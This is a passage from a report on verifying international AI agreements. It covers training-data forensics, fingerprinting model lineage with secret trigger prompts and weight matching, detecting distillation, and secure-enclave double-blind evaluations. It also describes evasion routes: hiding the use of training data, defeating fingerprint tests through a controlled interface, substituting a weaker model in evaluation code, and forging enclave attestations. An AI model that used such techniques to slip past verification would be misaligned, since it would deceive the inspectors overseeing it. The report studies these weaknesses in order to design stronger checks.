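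Training on the selected texts produced much of the same skill, but they were not the original documents. In the news experiment, their vocabulary overlapped with the real data by 85%, compared with 82% for random texts. The method could therefore suggest that a developer fine-tuned a model for a prohibited task without showing which documents the developer used. It also requires some knowledge of the training settings. The largest model in these experiments had 3 billion parameters.

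The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, can hold evidence about the mixture of data. A common type starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair, so the order of the joins shows which pairs were more common. Suppose "th" makes up 3% of pairs in English prose and none in computer code, while "()" makes up 2% of pairs in code and none in prose. If x is the share of code and the tokenizer joined "th" first, then

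3 × (1 − x) > 2 × x,

so code made up less than 60% of the text. Thousands of such comparisons could narrow the mixture considerably, provided the inspector had good samples of each kind of text. But developers can build a tokenizer from a separate sample or reuse someone else's, in which case it says little about the model's own training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the tokenizer as a target for membership tests too.

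### Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

An inspector who has the original weights can see that fine-tuning took place, because the weights have changed, but recovering the procedure is harder. Morris and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 and the model it came from both have public weights, yet outsiders have had to speculate about the data used to turn one into the other.

Distillation is easiest to detect if the stronger model's owner watermarked its answers beforehand. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up detectable traces of the watermark. A state that watermarked its own model's answers could look for those traces in a rival's model. Without a watermark, a similar style is weak evidence of distillation, because a developer may have collected AI-written text from the web without intending to copy a model.

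A model's behaviour also doesn't reliably show whether it was trained with reinforcement learning. A model that solves problems in long chains of reasoning might have learned to do this through reinforcement learning or by imitating another model's reasoning. Checking compliance with an agreement to limit reinforcement learning would therefore require a training record.

### When a test finds nothing

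A test may find no sign of a dataset because the developer did not use it or because the test is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many texts an inspector must examine to tell the difference. Let α be the share of the listed texts that the developer used. Let e be the gap between the average scores of used and unused texts, divided by the standard deviation of the unused scores. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number is about

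m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))².

If e is 0.5 and the developer used the whole list, 25 texts are enough. If the developer used 10% of the list, the inspector needs about 2,500 texts, and if it used 1%, about 250,000. Few lists of dangerous documents would be that long. In their experiments, Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples. They recommend simulating the test in advance instead, and cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits gave the correct answer.

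*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) tries to show directly that a developer did not use a dataset. It compares how two models rank the same documents by difficulty. If the suspect model has not trained on them, the rankings should largely agree. This could support a claim about one named dataset, but the claim "we used nothing else" covers every other text, including secret ones the Verifier has never seen. Hayes and colleagues also found that texts from early in training were harder to detect, so a Prover could train on a prohibited text early and let later training weaken its traces.

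### Checking a declared record

Forensics is more useful when the Prover has already declared a training record. Dataset inference needs a set of unused data comparable to the training data, which it otherwise lacks. The protocol by Choi and colleagues provides one by holding random items out of training. The Verifier can compare the finished model's loss on the declared and held-out text, and finding no difference would cast doubt on the record. The parameter count also has to be consistent with the declared chip time, and a tokenizer built from the declared data should reflect the declared data mixture.

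These checks need little computation. Running 2,000 texts of 512 tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or six minutes on one H100 at the efficiency Meta reported. A guarded computer could calculate the losses, or the Prover could prove in zero knowledge that they are correct, so the inspector would not need to take the weights away.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes re-running only part of the declared work. Forensic results could help the Verifier choose which part. A suspicious result would justify a closer look at the record but would rarely be strong enough to support an accusation. Even if the model matches the record, the Verifier needs re-execution and the chip accounts to look for undeclared text.

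## Can a model's descendants be recognised?

Fine-tuning, merging and pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller) all reuse existing weights, so a model's finished weights are much better evidence of which earlier model the developer started from than of how much computation or text went into training. The earlier model's owner can plant an identifying feature, or fingerprint, before releasing it, or an investigator can look for one that ordinary training left behind. Distillation is much harder to trace because it copies no weights.

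### Planting a secret answer

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to train a model to give a fixed, odd answer to a few secret prompts, called triggers. Most of the experiments used ten triggers, each containing random characters, and the answer was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training used at most 60 examples and, for a model with 13 billion parameters, took less than a minute on one A100 chip.

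To test a suspect model M, the owner sends it the n triggers x₁ to xₙ and counts how often it gives the secret answer y:

success rate = (number of triggers for which M(xᵢ) = y) / n.

The researchers planted triggers in 11 models and made 51 descendants by fine-tuning them on various datasets. In one version of the method, all the triggers still worked in every descendant, but the owner needs part of the suspect model's weights to run the test. Another version needs only an interface to the model. After improvements, all its triggers worked in 11 of 12 descendants, and 75% worked in the other.

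The researchers set the threshold for claiming ownership at 100% because the triggers worked so reliably, not to achieve a particular false-match rate. An owner could control that rate by picking a different answer at random for each trigger. With 1,000 possible answers, an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right one, however it behaves. If the owner requires at least two matches out of ten, the chance of a false match is about

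45 × (1/1,000)² ≈ 1 in 22,000.

The owner should also commit to the triggers and answers before releasing the model. Otherwise, the owner could question a rival's model first and present its replies as the secret answers. Each trigger is of limited use once the owner reveals it to prove a claim, because anyone else with a copy of the model can then block it.

### Matching the weights

Even an investigator with both models' weights cannot reliably recognise a descendant by measuring the distance between them. *Instructional Fingerprinting* reports an average distance of 145 between Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and Amber, an unrelated model of the same design, but 189 between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model descended from it. A Verifier relying on distance would therefore have judged Amber more likely than Llemma to be the descendant.

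Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a better clue in the order of a layer's units. Each unit has its own row of weights, which starts out random, so there is no reason for the first unit in one model to resemble the first unit in another. Fine-tuning changes a unit's weights but leaves it in the same position. The test works as follows:

1. It compares each unit in one model with every unit in the same layer of the other, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
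2. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. It measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) / (h × (h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner.

4. It converts ρ into a p-value, the chance of so strong a correlation between unrelated models, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

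Suppose a layer has five units. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. If they pair with 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the sum is 26 and ρ is −0.3. Five units are too few to prove much, but real layers have thousands. With 10,000 units, ρ for unrelated models typically falls within about 0.01 of zero, so a correlation of 0.05 or more would arise by chance only about once in 3.5 million comparisons.

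The p-value threshold limits the false-match rate. A Verifier that reports a match only when the p-value is below 10⁻⁶ has at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of wrongly matching an unrelated model, whatever data either developer used. If it compares a suspect with 1,000 other models, the chance of any false match is at most 1 in 1,000.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models that shared one architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama. It had 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2, yet the p-value for the two models was below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The test also linked Llama 2 to Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random weights, the test correctly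 found no relation.

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, should barely affect the test. Suppose a row has 4,096 weights that follow a bell curve, and the software rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values. The rounded row would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original, while two unrelated random rows typically score within 0.02 of zero.

This version of the test requires two models with the same architecture, and an owner can defeat it by disguising the weights, without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that runs text through both models and matches units by their activations. It does this separately for two linked parts of a layer and checks that the pairings agree. The new test traced two small Llama 3.2 models to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta had pruned them. It does not give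 exact p-values, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked much like valid p-values.

Neither version can distinguish a parent model from its child, or either of them from a sibling. If two states build on the same public model, their models will match even though neither state copied from the other. The Verifier would also have to compare both models with the public one, and use dated commitments to establish which model came first.

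### Comparing how models respond

Other methods compare models' internal representations or answers. *REEF* (2024) compares representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test of REEF that ran 200 statements through 34 models and compared the resulting patterns. Of 22 suspect models with known parents, REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 and among the top three for 21. Such rankings would help an investigator choose which models to examine but would be weak grounds for an accusation.

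These methods have no built-in false-match rate, so researchers estimate one from known cases. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how models' answers change when a few words in the prompt are misspelt. Its developers choose a score that at most 1% of unrelated models exceed, then count how many true descendants exceed it. The 149 models they use include fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). But this kind of estimate depends on how many unrelated models the researchers have. If 100 produce no false match, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The rate could also be higher for a rival's model that differs from those in the collection.

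Similar behaviour can also wrongly suggest that one model descends from another. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

### Following the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that works through an interface without a planted signal. It relies on the tendency of models to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their data randomly, so the order of the texts is unique to one training run.

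The owner takes a sample of its training texts and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. The test statistic is Spearman's correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the owner can first adjust for the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns. This adjustment cut the number of queries about tenfold. If the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation is due to chance, so the p-value again sets the false-match rate.

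The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1. To reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸, the owner needs roughly

n ≈ (5.6 / ρ)²

texts, or about 3,100 if ρ is 0.1 and 310,000 if it is 0.01. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, two families with public training data. They used 100,000 tokens for each Pythia descendant and 5 million for each OLMo descendant, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six models. Running 5 million tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour on one H100. The test can also work when the interface returns only words and not their probabilities.

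The test also revealed an apparent error in a public record. According to the documentation, the developers of one Pythia model had removed duplicates from its training data, but the test suggested, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that they had used the version with duplicates. A Verifier could check a declared training record in the same way.

An accuser could invent a training order to fit the suspect model's responses, so it must have committed to the real order before that model appeared. The protocol by Choi and colleagues would provide this commitment because it derives the order from a hash of the data. The accuser also reveals its training texts when it sends them to a rival's interface. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the training record to outside checkers, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles.

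If the owner has only text that the suspect model wrote, the simplest version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. A version that retrains the last part of the owner's model on reshuffled data needs only a few hundred. But in experiments with small models, this second version became unreliable once the suspect had fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as were used in its original training.

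### Why distillation leaves so little trace

A distilled model (the student) usually starts from its own random weights and learns by imitating the answers of another model (the teacher), so there is no reason to expect its units to line up with the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues therefore count the two as independent, and their test would be correct to report "no match".

A Verifier can identify the teacher only from the student's behaviour, and a resemblance may have an innocent cause, such as shared public text. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's. One version picks the most likely teacher from a list. A Verifier using a list would need a "none of these" option, because the real teacher might not be listed. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) looks for signs of a mixture-of-experts teacher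 using only queries to both models.

A watermark planted in the teacher gives clearer evidence. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) makes the teacher slightly favour a secret set of tokens in certain contexts. In tests with two different teachers, the detector flagged 79% and 81% of the texts written by their students, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% when the teachers had no watermark. If each text is independent evidence, a Verifier that requires three flags in ten texts would wrongly accuse fewer than 1 in 3,000 unrelated students and miss only about 1 in 10,000 students of the watermarked teacher. However, Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that further fine-tuning can remove a watermark that a student has learned.

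The table brings together the results for each way of changing a model. The figure for quantisation is the estimate made above.

| Change | Method | Result | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 45,000 to 219,000 examples | Trigger phrases | All triggers worked in all 51 models | Part of the weights |
| Similar fine-tuning | Trigger phrases, interface version | All triggers worked in 11 of 12 models, and 75% in the other | Prompts and answers |
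| Fine-tuning on 750 billion tokens | Matching of units | p below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Weights |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | Matching of units | Similarity of about 0.99, against 0.02 or less for most unrelated rows | Weights |
| Pruning from 8 billion to 3 billion or 1 billion parameters | Matching of activations | Source layers identified at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ | Weights |
| Merging by averaging fine-tuned copies | Order of training data | p of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 models, some of them merged | Prompts and answers, plus the parent's training order |
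| Distillation | Matching of units | No match expected | Weights |
| Distillation | Watermark in the teacher | 79% to 81% of students' texts flagged, against 1.3% to 1.4% for controls | Text written by the student |

The merging result shows that a merged model keeps traces of the common ancestor, but not which fine-tuned copies went into the merge. If a state averaged its own fine-tuned copy of a public model with a stolen one, the test would identify only the public model, which the state might admit to using.

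### When the owner wants to hide the descent

Few of the developers in these experiments were trying to conceal anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes against an opponent who has a copied model and controls the interface through which the owner must test it. For eight of the schemes, including instructional fingerprints and one designed to survive merging, none of the owner's test queries produced a valid match. For the other two, 94% and 65% of the queries failed. The models remained useful to ordinary users.

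A Verifier should therefore not rely on an interface that the suspect controls. A guarded machine could instead run the triggers on the committed weights. The suspect would then be unable to filter the answers, although it might still have altered the weights beforehand.

Fingerprints in the weights have so far been harder to remove. Zhu and colleagues replaced the main block of units in each of a model's 32 layers, one layer at a time, and trained the replacement from scratch. Their test still detected the model's relation to the original every time. *SELF* (2025), which uses a different summary of the weight matrices, reports that attempts to hide a model's origin damaged its performance but changed its fingerprint only slightly.

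*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) is more doubtful, warning that long further training and heavy pruning can change the weights enough to limit such methods. Some fingerprints do survive a good deal of both, as tests on Llemma and the small Llama 3.2 models show. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every possible disguise, and a state with a stolen frontier model would have the resources to search for a new disguise. Failing to find a match is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

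### Huawei and Alibaba

In July 2025, an unknown party called HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. HonestAGI gave two main pieces of evidence, according to the technology site TMTPost (zhangxinyue, 2025). It reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' attention weights, which control how a model relates each token to the others. It also pointed to a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

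Huawei's AI laboratory denied the claim the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the laboratory said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had made important innovations in the architecture. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the laboratory admitted referring to other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives.

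The copyright notice is good evidence of shared code, which Huawei's explanation covers, but weak evidence of shared weights. The correlation concerns the weights, but how much it proves depends on how often unrelated models score as high. Statistics that rise or fall steadily from the first layer to the last can correlate strongly even between unrelated models. Huawei had released the model openly, so researchers could settle more of the question by matching its units with Qwen's. The test by Zhu and colleagues has a version that works across architectures, which would suit two models of such different sizes.

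### The American accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. In July, Washington had threatened sanctions over alleged copying by Moonshot AI and other firms, and Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese examples (The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026)).

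*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. The evidence in press accounts concerns access to the American models. The agencies said the firms had sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions, and had bought subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* adds that the advisory described millions of exchanges and also named MiniMax and StepFun.

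China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and a pretext for an industrial monopoly. It said distillation was a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Access records can show that someone collected a model's answers, but not that a developer trained a particular model on them. The accuser also keeps these records, so the Chinese government has no reason to trust them without outside confirmation, such as payment records. DeepSeek has published the weights of some of its models, but comparing them with an American model's weights would not help, because a model trained on another's answers does not inherit its weights. If the American companies had watermarked their answers, a neutral laboratory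 could test the published models for traces of the watermark.

Even a positive result would settle only part of the dispute, because the two governments also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. An arms-control agreement would have to specify whether distillation is allowed and how to count it.

### Tracing a banned or stolen model

If a state suspects that a rival has stolen one of its models, the two states could load both models' weights into a guarded machine that runs the matching test and displays only "match" or "no match". Neither side would see the other's weights. A match would show that the models were related but not who had taken the original. Miqu's weights, for example, were public after the leak, so anyone could have built on them.

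An agreement might also ban a particular model because it had shown dangerous abilities. The Verifier can't confirm that every copy is gone, but it can compare each newly declared model with the banned one. At a threshold of 10⁻⁹, comparing 1,000 declared models with 1,000 banned ones would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false match, so the Verifier could take any match seriously.

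Lineage tests could also help verify compliance with a ceiling on computation. In the earlier example, a developer fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 and declared only its own small training run. Comparing the declared model with DeepSeek-R1 and other public models would reveal the undeclared 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This works only if the Verifier has the parent's weights, or at least its triggers or training order. If a state secretly trained the parent itself, the Verifier would have nothing to compare the declared model with, and would have to check from the training record that the model began with random weights.

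## Can a rival test a model without seeing it?

Lineage tests can show which model a developer started from, but not what the finished model can do. Measuring that requires giving the model questions and grading its answers. If the Verifier sends its questions to an interface that the Prover runs, the Prover can read them and train later models on them. If the Prover hands over the weights, the Verifier gets a copy of the model. A zero-knowledge proof of the score protects the weights but still shows the Prover the questions. A TEE, or secure enclave, can hide the weights and the questions if both sides trust the chip.

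### A test with secrets on both sides

Suppose an agreement sets a maximum score on a test of weapons knowledge. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for companies and outside evaluators that two states could adapt:

1. The Prover commits to its weights, and the Verifier commits to its questions.
2. One side starts an enclave on a server. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
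3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed list of the software it is running, and checks the list.
4. The two sides exchange fake versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's material.
5. The Prover submits the code that runs the model, and the Verifier submits the code that asks the questions and grades the answers. Each side reads the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
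6. Each side encrypts its secret so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it in.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases the score, erases its contents and shuts down.

The Prover has to read the grading code because a score can reveal more about the model than its performance. For example, the code could look up the number of layers in the model and report that as the score. A count of correct answers out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry about nine bits. Nine bits is enough to leak a design setting, but copying a 70-billion-parameter model this way would take more than 100 billion tests.

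The code may contain secrets too. Trask, Messing and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. These functions do ordinary calculations, such as adding two matrices, and cannot send data out. This keeps the hidden code from leaking the questions, but it does not guarantee an honest result, because neural networks also consist of ordinary calculations. The hidden part could contain a second, weaker model that answers in place of the declared one. A Verifier facing a rival state would want to read all the code that produces the answers, which would require the Prover to reveal the architecture.

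### Inside the enclave

A server's processor keeps its working data in separate memory chips, where the machine's owner could normally read it. When an enclave starts, the processor generates a new random key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory. The key never leaves the processor, so neither the operating system nor the cloud company's management software can read the data. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

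Encryption hides the data but does not show which program is handling it, so the enclave also uses measured boot. The processor hashes the first piece of software before running it, that software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the test program. The processor then signs the list of hashes, and the Verifier compares them with the hashes it expects.

The chip's manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that the chip's built-in signing key is genuine. The Verifier checks this certificate and then the chip's signature on the report. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, so that no one can replay an old report. The report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The Verifier uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so that only the enclave described in the report can read its questions.

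A matching hash is useful only if the Verifier knows which software produces it. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file and the same hash. One honest person can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash. This check does not work for the lowest layer, the chip's firmware, because Intel and AMD do not publish its source code.

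### What protection costs on AI chips

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support this. In confidential mode, the GPU produces its own signed report, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data and commands that pass between them. On the newer B200, the GPUs in a server also encrypt the traffic between them.

The calculations run at almost full speed, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with protection on and off on a server with eight B200s. Sending the GPU one command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without it. Software that bundles many commands into one avoids most of this delay, which explains the large gap between the first two rows of the table.

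| Work on B200 chips | Slowdown |
|---|---:|
| Running a model on one GPU, untuned software | 35% to 39% |
| Running a model on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so their results may not be fully independent. Other tests point to the same cause. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on the H200 was high for short inputs and small batches, and fell as inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified data transfer between processor and GPU as an important source of delay. The "less than 5%" figure that often appears in descriptions of these chips comes from Nvidia.

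Even the worst of these slowdowns adds far less time than a zero-knowledge proof. Running 1,000 questions of 512 tokens each through a 13-billion-parameter model takes about half a minute on an H100 at the efficiency Meta reported. A 40% slowdown would add about 13 seconds, while proving the same scores would take about 36 hours on an A100.

Model size is a bigger constraint than speed. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone would need 11 GPUs, more than an eight-GPU server holds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected traffic between servers, and Trask, Messing and colleagues list clusters of many servers as a goal for later work.

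### Trials so far

The 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute involved no real secrets. The model was GPT-2, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they ran the trial on an H100 with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

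In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that also lets the public check which model received which score. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with public weights, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. They had to compress the weights to 4 bits each to fit them into memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

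| | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 110 times slower and 48 times more expensive, mainly because it had no GPU. The compressed model produced 2.04 tokens per second on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, so the enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPU enclaves could bring the total overhead down to about five times. The later B200 measurements suggest it may be even lower.

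In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both sides had real secrets. Its partners were OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmark consortium MLCommons and AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on one H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud. AVERI used MLCommons prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

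According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. The technical report gives no scores, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how safe the model is, but it is evidence that cautious organisations will accept such an arrangement.

Much of the work remained manual. Trask, Messing and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. AVERI's staff also graded the model's answers, so the answers left the enclave as well as the score. A state would be reluctant to let a rival read its model's answers to questions about weapons. A grading program inside the enclave could replace the staff, but its mistakes would affect the score, and nobody outside could find those mistakes by reading the answers.

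AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design intended. Google's code for running the model used proprietary functions, and removing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting all of it. Outsiders could not fully reproduce some of the other software because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford demonstration on H100s that similarly required trusting Microsoft, because its cloud ran closed code. An evaluator may reasonably accept this dependence on a large company with a reputation to protect, but in a test between rival states it would be like letting the host of a warhead inspection supply and certify the detector.

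In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models, data or benchmarks confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement is meant to inform voluntary standards, and the announcement does not mention tests between rivals.

### The physical attacks of 2025

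In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. With such keys, an attacker could run AI workloads with no protection while presenting valid evidence that an Nvidia GPU was protecting them. Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier, but SecurityWeek notes that they worked only on the older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* works on DDR5, which servers with the latest enclaves use.

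A Prover who extracts the key from a chip could read the Verifier's questions, make up a score and put a valid signature on the report. If the Verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip, the Prover needs the key from only one chip.

Intel and AMD responded with advisories. Neither company designs its products to stop attacks that require physical access. That is defensible when a customer rents a server from a cloud company that guards its buildings and has no reason to attack its own machines. Under an arms-control agreement, however, the Prover may own the building and has a strong reason to attack the machine.

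Enclaves can also fail through ordinary software errors. WhatsApp uses AMD and Nvidia enclaves to summarise private messages without letting its parent company, Meta, read them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and found 28 problems, eight of which could have let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), also explains how Meta fixed the notable ones. Nvidia's part of such a system is harder to examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found that most components of Nvidia's GPU protection are closed, so the researchers had to study the system by intercepting messages between its parts.

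### Could two states accept either's chips?

Trask, Messing and colleagues state that an enclave is secure only if the chip's manufacturer and the company running the server do not collude against the user. Two rival states can't assume this, because a government may be able to force both companies to collude. If the United States tested a Chinese model on an American chip, China would have to worry that its weights could leak. If the chip were Chinese, the United States would have to worry that its test questions could leak and that the score could be faked.

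Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. They warn that this makes results harder to falsify but secrets easier to steal, because every chip receives the weights and the questions. Suppose each of two chips has an independent 10% chance of containing a weakness that a government can exploit. There is a 1% chance that both do, which a successful forgery would require, but a 19% chance that at least one does, which is enough for a leak. Duplication therefore suits models whose weights are already public much better than secret ones.

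Secure multiparty computation between the two chips could reverse this trade-off, because a thief would have to break into both. But one dishonest chip could falsify the score unless the protocol guarded against it.

The two sides could also buy a batch of servers, use some of them and take others apart. If they chose which to take apart at random after delivery, nobody could prepare a special machine for the test. The inspection would not reveal a weakness shared by every chip and invisible to inspectors, such as the chemically altered transistors in the chip-sabotage research. It would also not reveal a leaked signing key, because the chip itself would be normal.

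Guarding the machine jointly would help more. If both sides watched a server from delivery until they destroyed it, neither could attach equipment to it or substitute a report from a different machine. A server without a network connection also could not send the weights anywhere. Most of the security would then come from locks, guards and a narrow output, as with an information barrier for warheads, and the enclave would be a second layer of protection. This seems the most promising arrangement for current chips, although the two sides would still have to check the machine without learning its secrets.

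A jointly designed chip would reduce the dependence on one country's manufacturer, though someone would still have to make it. The chip could be much slower than the best AI chips and still be fast enough for some tests. Running 1,000 questions of 512 tokens each through a 70-billion-parameter model takes 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A chip with 1% of an H100's speed could do that in about five hours, if it had access to enough memory for the weights. Tests in which a model uses software tools on a long task would take far longer.

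The two states might not need to design the whole AI chip. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference distinguishes AI chips with built-in protection from systems that connect an AI chip to an enclave on the main processor. With the second design, the states could focus on building a processor they both trust and keep a commercial AI chip under guard beside it.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

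An enclave can tie a score to a particular model by hashing the weights it loads and including the hash in the signed result. If the hash matches that of the last checkpoint in the Prover's training transcript, the tested model is the one the Prover claims to have produced in the declared run. Hashes from the machines that serve users can then show whether the same model is in use.

Schnabl and colleagues automate this last check. After an audit, the enclave publishes a signed record of the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A second enclave, which answers users' prompts, downloads that record and runs only a model whose hash matches. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score, so a user can later prove which model produced the answer.

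A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights, since hidden instructions, filters and software tools can change what users receive. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A commitment under an agreement should cover at least these three.

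Small changes to a model's weights, such as those from compression, give it a new hash even if its answers stay almost the same. In *Attestable Audits*, an enclave can load the original model, compress it and sign a statement that links the two hashes. This proves where the compressed copy came from but not that it is equally capable. In the paper's trial, the compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge and the uncompressed one 58.9%, partly because the two setups also allowed different lengths of text. If an agreement had capped scores at 55%, the compressed copy would have passed and the original would have failed. The Verifier should therefore test the most capable version that the Prover keeps, and test again after any fine-tuning.

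These checks require enclaves on the machines that serve users. Without enclaves, the Verifier can instead re-run a sample of logged answers on the tested weights.

### What a correct enclave cannot repair

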